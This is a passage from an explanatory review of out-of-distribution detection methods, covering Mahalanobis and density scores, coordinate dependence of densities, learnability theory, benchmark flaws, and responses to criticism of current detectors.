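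The Oracle gives an estimate rather than a bound, because a linear classifier can miss a signal that other scores detect. In the earlier example where ID inputs had a second coordinate of ±6 and outliers had 0, a linear classifier would get 50% and kNN close to 100%.

The Oracle's results can also be too optimistic, because it may learn to recognise the outlier dataset rather than new classes in general. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tests for this by fitting detectors on some outlier datasets and scoring them on one that was left out. It traces an inflated gain to the identity of the datasets.

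### Signal that the score misses

Even when the features separate outliers from ID inputs, a score may give too much weight to directions that don't help distinguish them. Li and colleagues applied PCA to ID and outlier features together, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, this raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across two ResNets and two ViTs. On the ViTs, it closed nearly all the gap to the Oracle.

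The bank could not do this because choosing the directions requires outliers, and the right directions depend on the kind of outlier. On ViT-S/16, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. On the ViTs, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which are designed to find useful directions from ID data alone, were little better than plain Mahalanobis and sometimes worse.

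Scores based on logits have a further problem with ambiguous inputs. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the ID data, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. A network can also make the opposite error and be confident about an outlier. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

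Across 14 ImageNet networks and three outlier datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The table compares an ordinary network with the largest one.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The larger network does much better, but at this threshold it still accepts between a third and just over half of the outliers.

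Li and colleagues found similar errors in text. They trained BART, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on two other datasets. FPR95 was 95.0% to 95.7% on SNLI and 82.6% to 88.4% on QNLI, depending on the score. The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data and differs mainly in its source. A user might well want the model to classify those inputs.

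Combining features with logits did not reliably improve detection in tests by Li and colleagues. They tried ViM and a simpler score that adds normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The simpler score beat both of its parts for some networks on textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat Mahalanobis and MSP. A combination can correct errors that only one of its parts makes, but it cannot restore information missing from the features, because the network computes the logits from those features.

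Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible settings of the network's weights, have a different weakness. These settings agree more closely as in-distribution data accumulate, even though outliers are as likely as before. In one experiment with three known classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### Which outliers suit a density score?

If we knew the densities of ID and outlier features, p_in(h) and p_out(h), the best ranking would follow the ratio p_out(h)/p_in(h). A density score uses only p_in. The two rankings agree if outliers are spread uniformly over the feature space, because p_out is then constant. For other outliers, they agree only if the ratio rises whenever p_in falls.

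Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID density has an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking larger values as more unusual gives 92.1%, the best possible. A Gaussian model with its mean far below 0 produces this better ranking, even though it fits the ID data very poorly.

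But the badly fitted model does better only because all the outliers lie on the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would drop to 7.9%, while the perfect model would stay at 85.5%. If the outliers were split evenly between the two sides, the perfect model would give the best possible ranking. So ID density is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the outliers, though a different ranking may work better for a particular kind of outlier.

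With real features too, a better Gaussian fit does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted the usual Gaussian model to ResNet-50 features of ImageNet, then gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model fitted the ID data less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. This result comes from one network and one outlier dataset.

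### Density depends on the coordinates

Density rankings can change when we describe the same data differently, a more basic problem that Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A transformation divides the density at each point by the amount it stretches the space there.

Suppose a feature x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Squaring or cubing x loses no information, because we can recover x from the result.

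| Coordinate used | Density where x = 0.1 | Density where x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

With x, the first point looks more unusual. With x², the two are equal, and with x³ the second looks more unusual.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, there is an invertible transformation that makes ranking by density give the same order. They also show that in two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. An encoder could therefore produce exactly Gaussian features and still place a particular outlier near the centre and an ordinary query at the edge. Training features to follow a chosen distribution, as DRL tries to do, does not by itself prevent this.

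These proofs show that the problem can occur, but they don't establish how often it does in trained networks. Invertible linear transformations don't cause it, because they change volume by the same factor everywhere. But the adjustable length scaling that Janiak and colleagues tested is a practical example. It is invertible unless it makes all lengths equal, yet the best amount of scaling differed between outlier datasets.

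A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the transformation divides both by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios more promising, but the ratios require an explicit guess about how outliers are distributed. The relative Mahalanobis score makes one such guess by using all the ID data together as the background. A nonlinear transformation can still change its two Gaussian fits, so the score stays the same only if both fits are exact.

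### When can a detector be learned from ID data?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm trained only on ID data can reliably approach the best available detector as the amount of data grows, for every pair of ID and outlier distributions in some allowed set. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory from classification error to AUROC.

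Let R_in be the error on ID inputs and R_out the error on outliers. For classification error, learning requires that for every weight α from 0 up to 1,

min [(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

where each minimum is over the available detectors. In effect, one detector must come as close as we like to the lowest possible value of both errors at once.

This condition can fail when the two distributions overlap. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and outliers are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. Accepting everything makes R_in zero, and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But with α = 0.5, the left-hand side is at least 0.25. The best decision for inputs between 0.5 and 1 depends on how common outliers are, which cannot be determined from the ID data.

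Fang and colleagues prove that no useful set of detectors makes learning possible for all pairs of distributions. Even when the two distributions don't overlap, learning with fully connected networks is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so we can conclude little from the guarantee about learning from practical amounts of data.

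It is more realistic to assume a limited number of ID distributions, such as the bank's own queries. If the inputs are also bounded, learning as measured by classification error is possible exactly when a single detector can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID error and the lowest outlier error for every outlier distribution allowed with those data. Fang and colleagues call this condition compatibility, and argue that it is plausible for far outliers that differ clearly from the ID images in content and style. It is less plausible if customers may ask for any unsupported banking service in words that also fit a supported one.

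These are worst-case results. A detector can still work well on the outliers that customers send, even if no algorithm can guarantee good performance on every outlier distribution in the allowed set.

### Replies to the criticism

Detectors work well on many far outliers, as pretrained RoBERTa did in Uppaal and colleagues' experiments. The 66.5% average that Li and colleagues report is for MSP, which is not the best score available. Müller and Hein's scaled Mahalanobis score had a far lower average, though on different networks and outliers.

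*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outliers from ImageNet's validation set. One network, EVA02-L, had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on other outlier datasets but 65.0% on this one, where no combination of network and detector got below 64.4%. However, cleaning 11 popular outlier datasets lowered average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so some apparent detection errors come from faulty benchmarks.

Another reply is that richer pretraining may keep information that a narrow classifier loses. Li and colleagues agree that it usually helps, and their ViT-G/14 results support this. They also point out that some strong networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the classes in ImageNet-OOD. For these networks, the benchmark is a poor test of unseen classes, but a user would still benefit from the better features.

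Fine-tuning can remove information learned in pretraining. *Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes transferring some of it back from a frozen DINOv2 network during training. Even if this works, in-distribution data alone would still not be enough to determine which of the extra feature directions matter.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), an independent researcher's direct response to Li and colleagues, tests a detector that measures how a document classifier's features change when parts of the network are switched off. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, although a linear classifier trained with outlier labels separated outliers from in-distribution documents perfectly. The detector failed because the benchmark mistakenly used office memos as outliers, though the network had been trained on that class. Removing memos from training raised the detector's AUROC to 91.1% and that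 of the Mahalanobis score on ordinary features from 55.5% to 93.7%.

Even after the correction, no detector without outlier labels closed the gap with the linear classifier, which reached 87% to 100% in 19 clean settings. On one newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88.2%, while the other detectors got between 51% and 60%. These results support the claim that detectors miss usable signal, although the linear classifier used the measurements of feature changes, while the Mahalanobis and kNN scores used the ordinary features.

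In other cases, the features seem to limit detection. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, compares 15 detectors with classifiers trained on outlier labels. On two tasks, these classifiers reached an AUROC of about 60%, less than 5 points above the best detector. On three others, the classifiers and the best detector were both near chance, so a better detection score would probably not have helped.

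A deployment may also need to catch only some kinds of outlier. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions. By that standard, flagging an ambiguous query can be useful even when the training data supports it.

If the bank knows which foreign requests to expect, it can train on examples of them, but this may not help it detect others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble those outliers, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.
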